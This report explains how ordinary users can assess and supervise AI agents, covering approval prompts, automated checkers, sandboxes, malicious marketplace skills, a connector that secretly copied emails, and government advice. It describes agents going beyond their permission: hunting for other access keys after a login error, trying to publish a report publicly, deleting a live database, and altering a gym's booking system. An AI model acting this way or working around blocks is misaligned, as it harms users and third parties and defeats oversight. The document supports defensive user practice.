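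They checked some requests more carefully than others, which is a sensible way to handle so many. About 77% looked more closely at requests to change or delete something or to gain wider powers, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. More than half were also more willing to approve requests from a tool or vendor they trusted, but that trust is a poor reason not to check a request.

Planting a dangerous request is a better test than counting approvals. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

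That decline fits habituation, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people protecting their own work would probably do better. In an earlier laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt describe, more than 40% of participants said the setting influenced them to click through a warning. Anthropic was also arguing for fewer questions when it published these results. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 47.7% of practitioners who said they read requests carefully.

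### How people outside the software industry answered

The best evidence about lay users comes from Yan's experiment with a simulated day, mentioned earlier. None of its 113 participants worked in software. The assistant they supervised attempted 18 actions involving email, travel and errands, of which 11 were part of the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Yan compared three kinds of control:

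- **A question every time.** Participants allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **A model as a filter.** A language model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far.
- **Rules written in advance.** Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

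People who answered every question blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 53.9% in the group with the filter and 39.6% in the group with rules. After statistical adjustment, the rules group's blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that answered every question, and 14.5 points lower than the filter group's. The 14.5-point difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

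The rules did little because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant later attempted the action, they usually approved it. The table shows how often they approved each unrequested action when asked.

| Unrequested action | Question every time | Model as a filter | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
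| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Some of these approvals were reasonable, since a call to the airport does little harm and a person may be glad of the insurance. But more than a third of the people who answered every question let the assistant permanently delete a document it had no reason to touch. When the assistant asked people in the rules group about actions they had said "never" to in an earlier questionnaire, they approved 24 of 56.

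Habituation probably doesn't explain most of this, since the simulated day included at most 18 questions. People who answered all 18 spent about eight seconds on each. They may have assumed that an assistant would suggest only useful things. Yan can't say why the rules group approved more. The money and messages were also imaginary, so people may be more careful with their own. All three groups reported feeling in control, which suggests that being asked can reassure people without protecting them much.

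### What happens after a refusal

Refusing an agent permission for one action may not stop it from pursuing the same result another way. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other access keys on its own initiative. It also reports that, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated checker blocked it. Both agents had run into technical obstacles rather than refusals, but an agent that treats a refusal as another obstacle could behave the same way.

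When Claude Code's checker blocks an action, the software tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. It also checks whatever the agent tries next. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops and asks the user. This is safer than relying on the agent to cooperate, but a dangerous workaround can still succeed if the checker misses it.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if a person stops an agent from deleting 400 emails by clicking "Deny", the agent can't tell whether to leave them all alone or delete all but the ones from the bank.

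### Asking at better moments

Wang, Li and Tian say that current agents make owners choose between fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy. Frequent questions give owners a say in everything but wear them out. "Always allow" reduces the questions, but each use gives the agent more freedom, and few products help people narrow it again. The researchers suggest asking only about risky actions, so that questions are rare enough to notice. This works only if the software can tell which actions are risky.

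Zhou and colleagues studied when to check an agent's work. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and one mistake spoils everything after it, the agent completes ten steps correctly only about 35% of the time. A check at the end will usually find a problem, and the user then has to search all ten steps for its source. Checking after every step avoids that search but takes more of the user's time.

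The method estimates the time needed to check the work, find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps, then chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In one five-step example, the agent had a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right, 90% for the third and 85% for each of the last two. After step 1, the best plan was to check at steps 2, 3 and 5.

In a test with 48 people on simulated shopping, image-editing and game tasks, checks along the way cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. These results concern ordinary mistakes that the agent can fix by redoing the work, not attacks or permanent losses. An agent can't take back an email it has sent to the wrong person, so a schedule that saves the most time could put the check after the email is sent.

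### Letting software decide

Automated approval replaces most questions with a program that checks each action. Claude Code's checker is itself a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so text planted in those can't address it directly. A separate program scans that material for prompt injection. Anthropic and its earlier article report how often the checker missed dangerous actions:

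| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of the agent overstepping, March 2026 | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the test with 1,053 people, August 2026 | 11% |
| Attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements, August 2026 | 7% |

In March the checker also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. That is a low rate of false alarms, and each one usually requires only another attempt.

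The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" some work as consent to overwrite part of it.

The checker blocked 89% of the commands, while the paid testers refused 13.6% of the same ones. But Anthropic acknowledges that someone who reviews every action attentively might be less protected after switching to the checker. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the automated ones. However, users had chosen how to work, so the two groups may have been doing different things.

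An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections against three Claude models with automated approval on, and none succeeded. The checker accounts for little of this, because only 0.09% of injections succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. All these figures come from Claude Code. Anthropic has since extended automated approval to its other apps but hasn't published equivalent figures for tasks such as sorting email or booking travel, which matter more to lay users.

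A sandbox, by contrast, is a closed-off area where the agent can work without reaching the rest of the computer, so it can protect files outside even when nobody is paying attention. But useful work often requires access to things outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that each new ability needs setting up and that access to the internet or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang, Li and Tian attribute to overly broad sandbox settings.

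Sandboxes have no published error rate comparable to the checker's, but 39 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories discussed earlier concerned flaws in the container meant to confine the agent. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That makes more sense for a programmer whose agent needs only one folder of code than for a parent whose agent reads the family's email, because a sandbox on the computer can protect the photos stored there but not the inbox the agent has permission to use.

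## A good trial run and a reassuring manner

People who have just installed an agent will probably start with something small, such as a weather forecast or a list of the week's appointments. If the results look right and the agent is pleasant to deal with, they give it bigger jobs and more access. A trial is the best way to find out whether an agent is useful, but it is evidence of safety only if a harmful agent would have behaved differently during it and the person would have noticed.

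### What a trial can reveal

In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates spent about 45 minutes each with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. Beforehand, 19 expected the agent to be moderately or very useful, 15 were concerned about security and unintended actions, and 14 were concerned about the privacy of their files or accounts. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks but not before starting, so the study can't show whether the session raised or lowered it. The table gives the average ratings.

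| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 objected to that, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The study's term for this is "delegation regret", which means regretting that the agent acted without approval, not that it made a mistake. The task was to draft and send an email, so the agent had arguably done as it was told. One student admitted asking it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised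 that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

These students learned that this version of OpenClaw sends emails without asking. Trials are good at revealing agents that overstep often and visibly. The study is less clear about why the email bothered people so much, because it was the only task in which the agent sent anything to another person, and everyone did the tasks in the same order.

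By the end, 18 of the 20 considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot. They also agreed strongly that it had potential for ordinary people as well as experts (4.70 out of 5).

### Noticing that something is wrong

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone has tampered with an agent, which had not happened to the students' agent. The researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific and gave each of them three of nine tasks, with a purpose-built agent for each task. In every scenario, the researchers had interfered with what the agent read, what it remembered or how it used its tools, so that it worked against the user.

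Some scenarios involved everyday tasks. An agent comparing taxi services added $10 to one company's price. A secretary agent booked a medical appointment and then put the user's health details into a flight booking. An email agent sent private information to an outsider and deleted the evidence. In others, hidden text in a CV influenced an agent's ranking of job applicants, or a programming assistant recommended a malicious software package.

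Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and only 2.7% could also correctly describe what had happened. The paper sometimes calls both figures "perception", but the first measures vague suspicion and the second measures understanding of the attack.

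The 8.6% may be a share of tasks rather than people. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. That 28% includes people who had stronger warnings, but it is still hard to reconcile with the lower figures unless each person's three tasks are counted separately. The group sizes are also unclear, because the paper's text describes three groups of about 100, while its tables give 183, 60 and 60.

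The study also had no comparison group whose agents did nothing harmful, so we don't know how many people would have answered "unsure" anyway. Some of the attacks were also very hard to notice. A user could have discovered the false taxi price only by checking with the taxi company, which defeats the purpose of having an agent compare prices. The low figure therefore shows that a result can look fine to nearly everyone when the agent has done something harmful, but not that people were careless.

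The participants were not typical lay users. Just over half used AI of this kind every day, 89.1% had a university degree, and 39.3% worked in IT or other technical jobs.

### Confusing usefulness with security

Li and colleagues identified six habits of thought in the participants' comments. People became absorbed in the task. They checked the first few results and trusted the rest. They accepted known risks because the agent saved so much work. They assumed that an agent that performed well must also be safe. They took security notices as a sign of a well-made system. They also relaxed after good experiences, which resembles the declining attention to approval requests described earlier. Li and colleagues illustrate each habit with quotations but don't report how many people showed it, so it is hard to say which matters most.

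The assumption that a capable agent is safe matters particularly in a trial, because an agent can do its job well and harm its user in the same run. The taxi agent, for example, produced a clear comparison in which only one company's price was wrong. An attacker has good reason to keep the useful part working, since people soon get rid of a tool that fails.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that people may look only at whether the agent has finished, whether the output seems plausible or whether the resulting program runs. Some participants did this deliberately to save effort on work that mattered little, which is sensible. Others did not realise at the time that they had stopped checking.

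Technical knowledge didn't seem to help. In the disclaimer group of *Are You Sure?*, 6.8% of people with advanced IT or coding skills noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. The experts also did slightly worse in the other two groups. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of what an agent produces but assume it worked honestly. However, the paper reports no significance test for these small differences, and a gap of 2.8 percentage points could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that nobody has shown experts to be better at this than other people.

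Confidence didn't predict who noticed the attacks either. People who were sure they could spot problems with AI noticed 8.04% of them, and less confident people noticed 8.89%. The gap was much larger between people who had little trust in the agent's output during a task (23.19%) and those who had more (7.02%). Li and colleagues treat low trust as a cause of noticing, but participants reported both after the task, so some of them probably lost trust because they had noticed something.

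### Notices that reassured and warnings that helped

The experiment compared three kinds of warning. The first was the disclaimer at the start, which only 24% of its group noticed. The second was an icon and a short warning beside every answer, and 20.0% of that group reported something unusual. The third was an alert that appeared when the agent's output looked suspicious, stopped the work and required the user to respond. In that group, 25.0% reported something unusual, and 17.2% apparently identified the attack correctly.

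Interrupting people with alerts helped, but most of them still missed the problem. The alerts worked best when checking was easy. For cover letters, where users could spot an odd spelling by reading the page, 6.3% noticed something with the disclaimer and 40% with alerts. For web searches, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose less for the taxi comparison (7.9% to 15%) and email (9.3% to 15%), where users who took the alert seriously would have had much more to investigate.

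People who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the attack often said they trusted AI systems more afterwards. One participant wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". This reaction is partly reasonable, since an agent with working alerts may well be safer than one without them, but the agent these people had just used had harmed them. In the group with alerts, those who missed the attack also rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96).

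### Leaks of personal information

People may notice more when the harm involves facts they know well. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 450 people in the United States for real information about themselves, including things they wanted to keep from coworkers or relatives. An agent then spoke for each person in a simulated group chat about work or a family trip.

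The researchers gave the agent all of the person's information, only the part the person was willing to share, or none of it. They also varied how freely the agent could act. Some agents needed approval for every message, some never asked for it, and some asked only when a separate program detected something sensitive in a message.

Trust was lowest when the agent had all the information. On the study's scale, it was 0.97 higher when the agent had none and 0.88 higher when it had only what the person was willing to share. Full access lowered trust less when the agent asked only about sensitive messages. People with this agent also felt more in control than people who approved every message, although they had less control.

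Among people whose agent had all the information, 62.7% recognised that it had revealed something they had marked as private. The figure was 68% with the agent that asked about sensitive messages, 62% with the one that always asked and 58% with the one that never asked. This is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that asking selectively helps people identify leaks, because with about 50 people in each group, the difference between 68% and 62% is only three people.

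These rates are far above the 8.6% in *Are You Sure?*. More than a third of participants still missed the secret, even though it was their own, it appeared in a chat they could read, and the researchers asked specifically about sensitive information. They had said what they wanted to keep private only minutes earlier. The detector also missed 61 messages that contained sensitive information. A user who felt in control because the agent had asked about some messages could not tell that it had let others through.

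### A fluent and friendly manner

People also judge an agent by how it communicates. Several experiments have found that a humanlike manner raises trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites one in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model's warmth and apparent grasp of what the user was thinking affected everything the researchers measured, including trust and perceived usefulness.

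*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that humanlike names, faces and conversation make a system seem more competent, well-meaning and honest. It argues that they should therefore make the system seem less risky. None of this research was about people deciding whether to keep a newly installed agent, but there is no obvious reason they would react differently.

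A developer can give any system a humanlike manner, so this manner is probably about as common in unsafe agents as in safe ones. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) warns that scammers can exploit humanlike language. If so, they would have even more reason than honest publishers to make an agent charming.

Users can compare an agent's explanation of its work with what happened, but they don't always do so. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. The paper also cites evidence that people prefer and trust overly agreeable models, so an agent that praises its owner's ideas may seem more reliable than one that points out a problem. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent's statements of confidence may also mislead users. The paper suggests testing whether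 people judge better when they see measured reliability figures instead.

Asking an agent whether it is safe isn't a reliable check. A dishonest publisher can write the reassuring answer into the agent's instructions. Even without such instructions, the agent may answer wrongly because it can't detect the problem. If a connector secretly copies every email to a stranger but reports only that the email was sent, the agent gets no sign of the copying. It makes more sense to have a separate assistant read an add-on's files before installation, as suggested earlier.

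### What thirty good runs prove

Suppose an agent fails in a fixed share *f* of its runs, and one run has no effect on the next. Then:

**chance of n clean runs in a row = (1 − f)ⁿ**

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean runs, set this chance to 5% and solve for *f*. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so:

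**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than 5% of such trials would be clean. The approximation is poor for very short trials, so the table also gives the exact figure.

| Clean runs | 3 ÷ n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

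Thirty good runs, perhaps a week of regular use, feel like a lot, but they can't rule out a failure rate of about one run in ten. That doesn't mean the agent is likely to fail that often.

Rare failures are even harder to find. An agent that fails once in 300 runs has about a 90% chance of getting through a 30-run trial without a failure. Someone who then gave it five tasks a day could expect about six failures in the first year. That hardly matters if the failure is a badly formatted table, but it matters a great deal if the agent deletes a folder or pays the wrong person.

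Bayes' rule also shows that a clean trial is strong evidence against frequent failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent is unsafe, and that a safe agent never fails. If unsafe agents fail in one run out of ten, 30 clean runs lower the chance that the agent is unsafe from 5% to about 0.2%. If they fail in one run out of 300, the same 30 runs lower it only to about 4.5%.

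This arithmetic assumes that the user notices whenever something goes wrong, but users can miss problems. Suppose an agent did something harmful in every run, and its user had an 8.6% chance of noticing each time. There would still be about a 7% chance that all 30 runs looked clean. The real figure would probably be higher, because a person who misses a problem once is likely to miss it again.

The 3 ÷ n bound also depends on conditions that are hard to meet with an agent:

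- **The trial resembles later use.** Thirty weather forecasts say little about how an agent will handle an inbox, where strangers can send it text.
- **Nothing changes.** An update to the agent, the model or an add-on starts the count again.
- **Nobody is choosing the moment.** A prompt injection arrives when an attacker sends it, and a dishonest publisher can behave well until enough people have installed the product.

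### Add-ons that turned harmful later

Attackers have already used a clean period of this kind. In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported finding dozens of malicious skills in public marketplaces. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes one group that imitated the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. When the copies appeared on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 July, they were identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions that led agents to run a program that stole passwords and access keys.

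Anyone who tried one of these skills in the first six days would have had a good trial, because the skill contained nothing harmful yet. Even after 11 July, a trial might have gone well, because the harmful instructions were in a separate document that the agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A user who already had Paperclip running might not have triggered them.

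By then the skills looked popular. On the day they became harmful, they were eighth on the marketplace's list of trending skills, and the six of them on that list together had 46,600 installations. The whole group passed 1.7 million installations before the marketplace removed it on 2 August. Zenity Labs stresses that the 1.7 million is not a count of people, and it doesn't know how many victims there were. The files the program searched for suggest that the targets were mainly developers.

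The same attacker also put two harmful packages in PyPI, a public library of Python software. Other researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed up for three weeks. Zenity (2026) has since launched a free service that runs skills in a closed-off environment and records what they do. This is also a kind of trial, but it looks for things a user can't see. It can still miss a skill that is harmless when tested but turns harmful later, as the scans did in AIR's experiment.

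An earlier case involved "postmark-mcp", a connector that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. Postmark was not involved. Somebody had copied the company's genuine connector and published the copy under the same name on npm, another public software library. The first 15 versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also identifies 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

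Koi, which discovered the change, says it shows how a tool can be legitimate for months and then become malware, but this connector seems to have been clean for a much shorter time. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded it on 15 September 2025 and released the harmful version two days later. Someone who doesn't check the dates could mistake fifteen versions for a long record. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were using the connector, but this is a guess based on weekly downloads, and The Hacker News gives a total of only 1,643 downloads.

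Testing the harmful version would not have helped most users, because the emails still reached the right people with the right text and the agent received the usual confirmation. To find the problem, a user would have had to check the records of sent mail for an unfamiliar hidden recipient, which few people would think to do while everything worked. When Koi contacted the developer, they deleted the connector from npm without replying, but copies already installed could keep forwarding users' email.

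## A safer way to decide, worked through

A clean trial can't show what an agent will do after its next update, and most other cues only help a person judge the publisher. A lay user can still limit in advance the worst damage an agent could do. The eight steps below are ordinary precautions in a workable order, but nobody has tested them as a set.

### Eight steps and when to stop

1. Confirm the source. Type the maker's address by hand or follow a link from the maker's own documentation. The Hacker News (2026) is one of several outlets to report fake OpenClaw installers that steal data. Stop if it isn't clear who wrote the page or who publishes the add-on.
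2. List what the agent could reach. Write down every account, folder and saved password it could use, and what someone could do with two of them together. A mailbox, for example, often opens other accounts through password-reset links. Stop if the list includes something you couldn't bear to lose and the next two steps can't take it off.
3. Remove what the task does not need. Try the task without the add-on first, and choose read-only access where the service offers it. Neither a thief nor a confused agent can misuse access that the agent doesn't have. Stop if the agent won't run without access unrelated to its job.
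4. Use a separate account or device. A new email address, a separate browser profile and a computer account without administrator rights help keep a mistake away from everything else. Stop if the agent could still open the things you meant to protect.
5. Cap spending. Limit both what the agent can buy and what the language model can cost. Zheng and colleagues describe a simple query that ran up several hundred dollars in model fees because the model kept fetching the same file. Set the limits with the bank and the model provider, and turn off automatic top-ups. Stop if the only limit is an instruction to the agent.
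6. Keep a backup the agent can't reach. A drive that stays plugged in doesn't count. Agents sometimes delete the wrong files, so restore one file to check that the backup works. Stop if it doesn't come back.
7. Know how to revoke access. Disconnect the agent once, from the email provider's own settings, before connecting anything important. Then ask the agent to read the newest message. Stop if it still can.
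8. Recheck after updates. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how an attacker got a malicious package into an official update of Cline, a coding agent. Stop using the agent if a new version demands access that you ruled out in step 3.

The last step needs a limit, because OpenClaw's updates have come too often for most people to repeat the whole procedure each time. They could more realistically recheck when an update requires new access, and otherwise once a month.

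### How official advice compares

Governments have written their most detailed advice for organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies advise never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and extending access gradually. Much of the other advice, such as requiring fresh cryptographic proof of an agent's identity before every privileged action, needs specialists to carry out.

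Lay users can easily adopt one of its less technical suggestions, which is to consider whether a repetitive job needs an agent at all. A simpler tool may do it with less risk.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a short notice that also covered individuals and families. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and that it removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo that removal. The agency advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, not give them broad access, and review what they do. It promised more guidance for individuals. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice for organisations that month and was still preparing its formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger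 Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Other authorities have been more specific. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) has a separate list for individuals. CGTN (2026) reports Chinese guidance for ordinary users of OpenClaw. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man gives individuals and businesses the same advice. The table compares these with the guide for non-technical users by Zheng and colleagues.

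| Step | Zheng and colleagues | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | China's guidance, from CGTN | Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the source | Official store and a scanner | Trusted sources with a verifiable origin | Not mentioned | Control who can add connectors |
| List the reach | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Define what the agent may do |
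| Remove access | Only necessary permissions | Keep passwords, financial records and personal data away | No private data | Read-only where possible |
| Separate account or device | Standard account, on a separate device or cloud machine | Not on devices with sensitive data | Dedicated device, virtual machine or container | Not mentioned |
| Cap spending | Prepaid credit for the model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Caps on spending and repeated attempts |
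| Keep a backup | Before risky jobs and updates | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Revoke access | Replace keys every few months, or at once if exposed | Replace keys regularly | Not mentioned | Replace keys after an incident |
| Recheck after updates | Review settings after every upgrade | Update promptly | Use the latest version | Not mentioned |

All four recommend limiting the agent's access, and three recommend separating it from everything else. Only Zheng and colleagues mention backups, although backups are probably the easiest of these protections for a lay user to understand.

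Advice differs on when to update. Zheng and colleagues suggest installing security fixes immediately but waiting three to five days for other updates, while watching the forums for complaints. Singapore's agency wants prompt updates because OpenClaw fixes security flaws so often. The Postmark copy turned harmful two days after it first appeared, and waiting would have helped only if somebody had noticed the change during the wait. Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer. Zheng and colleagues' compromise is sensible, but an attacker who controls an update can label it a security fix.

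Several of the authorities also recommend human approval for important actions. The eight steps leave it out because people pay less attention to approval requests over time, so it works better as an extra precaution than as the main one. *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends having the system enforce approval, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to ask. DIGIT reports similar British advice not to rely on prompting alone.

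The biggest disagreement is over which tasks to allow. MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority called OpenClaw a "Trojan horse" and asked people to keep such tools off sensitive systems. Taken literally, this and the Australian advice would rule out using an agent for most personal email, one of the main reasons to have one. IMDA acknowledges that an assistant needs broad access to be helpful. People who find the strict advice unrealistic may ignore all of it, so they also need advice on reducing the harm.

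### Whether the advice works

No published study appears to have tested whether lay users follow any of this advice, or whether they suffer less harm when they do. Zheng and colleagues leave such a study to future work. The agencies admit in their joint guidance that current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

Some of the advice for non-technical users is also harder to follow than it looks. Zheng and colleagues say their steps need no specialised security knowledge, yet they tell readers to store keys in environment variables and run "openclaw doctor --fix" after each upgrade. They also made a skill that applies many of the settings automatically. It could help a great deal, but they offer it on their own website while telling readers to install add-ons only from ClawHub.

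Their advice to rely on a single scanner is weak too. They cite an analysis of 67,453 skill submissions in which three scanners rarely agreed. More than 80% of the flagged skills drew a warning from just one scanner, and only 0.69% from all three.

Technical users give broadly similar advice. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts 543 suggestions from OpenClaw practitioners into seven strategies:

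- least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access it needs;
- isolation;
- monitoring;
- reviewing add-ons and their origins;
- managing passwords and keys;
- human approval;
- restricting network access.

This is evidence of what practitioners recommend, not of what works. Neither backups nor spending caps have a category of their own.

The case for the eight steps therefore rests mostly on how the limits work. If a card holds only $200 and has no overdraft, an agent can't spend $20,000 with it, whatever the model does. It's unclear whether people will set up such limits correctly and leave them in place.

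### An agent to sort email and pay bills

Suppose someone has $20,000 in a bank account and wants OpenClaw to sort their email and pay their bills. They have found a ClawHub skill for the job. It has many downloads and comes first in the search results, and their agent recommends it.

For illustration, take a starting risk of 11.9%, the rate in Koi's first audit of ClawHub, and assume that each of the three cues halves the odds that the skill is malicious. The current rate may well be lower, and nobody has measured how much these cues are worth. The starting odds are 341 ÷ 2,516, or about 0.136. If the cues are independent:

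**0.136 × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 0.017, a probability of about 1.7%**

But these cues could all come from one number. ClawHub has ranked skills partly by downloads, and in Silverfort's test an agent chose a skill because of its high score. If so, the three cues count once:

**0.136 × ½ ≈ 0.068, a probability of about 6.3%**

The expected loss is the probability that a skill is malicious multiplied by the money it can reach. It is an average over many people in the same position, and this version assumes that a malicious skill takes all of that money.

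| How the cues count | Chance of malice | Expected loss with $20,000 exposed | Expected loss with $200 exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11.9% | $2,387 | $24 |
| Once | 6.3% | $1,269 | $13 |
| Three times | 1.7% | $333 | $3 |

If the user exposes the whole $20,000 account, the average loss is $333 even on the most favourable reading of the cues. If they expose only $200, the average loss is $13 even on the less favourable reading. To get the loss that low with $20,000 exposed, they would need eight independent cues of the same strength, and hardly any skill has that many.

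The limit matters more when someone installs many skills. If ten skills each have an independent 1.7% risk of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 15%. The table also leaves out prompt injection and honest mistakes. The limit caps the money lost to those too, whereas a high download count offers little protection against either.

*AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) reports calls for safeguards, limits and oversight when agents move money. IMDA goes further and advises individuals not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw for financial transactions. That is good advice for most bills, because a direct debit can pay them and the agent can send a reminder about the rest. The user could reasonably follow the advice and end the decision there.

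If the user still wants the agent to pay bills, they could open a new email address for bills and a separate bank account holding $200, and give the agent access only to those two. If the bank allows it, they should also restrict payments to companies they already know. An agent that pays every bill it receives may also pay a fake one, so a criminal may not need prompt injection.

The $200 limit applies only until the user adds more money. If they top up the account every month and miss the thefts for six months, they could lose $1,200. They should therefore read the statement before each top-up.

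It is safer to give the job of sorting the main inbox to a separate agent. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one that can do everything. The sorting agent could read and label messages but not be able to send email, open web pages or make payments. The two agents should not share a memory or pass messages to each other automatically. Otherwise, an instruction planted in an email could spread from the sorting agent to the other one.

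The loss of private data can't be capped or refunded like the loss of money. Once someone has copied a medical letter, the user can't get the copy back. Giving the agent access only to a mailbox for bills reduces what can be stolen, but IMDA points out that even a non-malicious agent may send the mailbox's contents to the company that runs its language model.

Access to the main inbox can also defeat the spending cap. If that inbox receives password-reset links for the main bank account, someone who gets a link may be able to reach the $20,000. The $13 figure holds only if nothing the agent can reach gives access to the main account. Before connecting the inbox, the user should make sure that the bank requires more than an emailed link to reset a password, such as a code sent to a phone the agent can't access.

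### Who should carry the burden

Eight steps are a lot to ask of someone who only wanted help with email. Many people will skip most of them, and those with the least time or confidence will probably skip the most. Having thousands of users check the same skill separately is also inefficient when a marketplace could check it once. And no amount of care by users protects outsiders, such as the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list because of somebody else's agent.

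These are good reasons to move much of the work to developers, marketplaces and the law. Users still have to do some of it, because only they know which of their emails are private or how much money they can afford to lose.

#### Limits built into the product

Developers could ship agents with narrow access already enforced, so that lay users have to make an effort to widen it. Pirch and colleagues describe NemoClaw, a wrapper released in March 2026 that runs OpenClaw in a container, separate from the rest of the computer, and prevents the agent from changing its own configuration. The study of practitioners' suggestions similarly concludes that developers should build controls into the agent rather than leave them as advice to users.

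Of these proposals, only an enforced limit can guarantee anything about an agent's behaviour, and only if the limit holds. Zheng and colleagues cite tests in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios, with sandbox escapes among the hardest to stop. IMDA warns that basic containers may not isolate an agent well enough. Tighter limits also make an agent less useful, and a developer who ships them may lose users to a rival whose agent does more without any set-up.

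#### Independent tests

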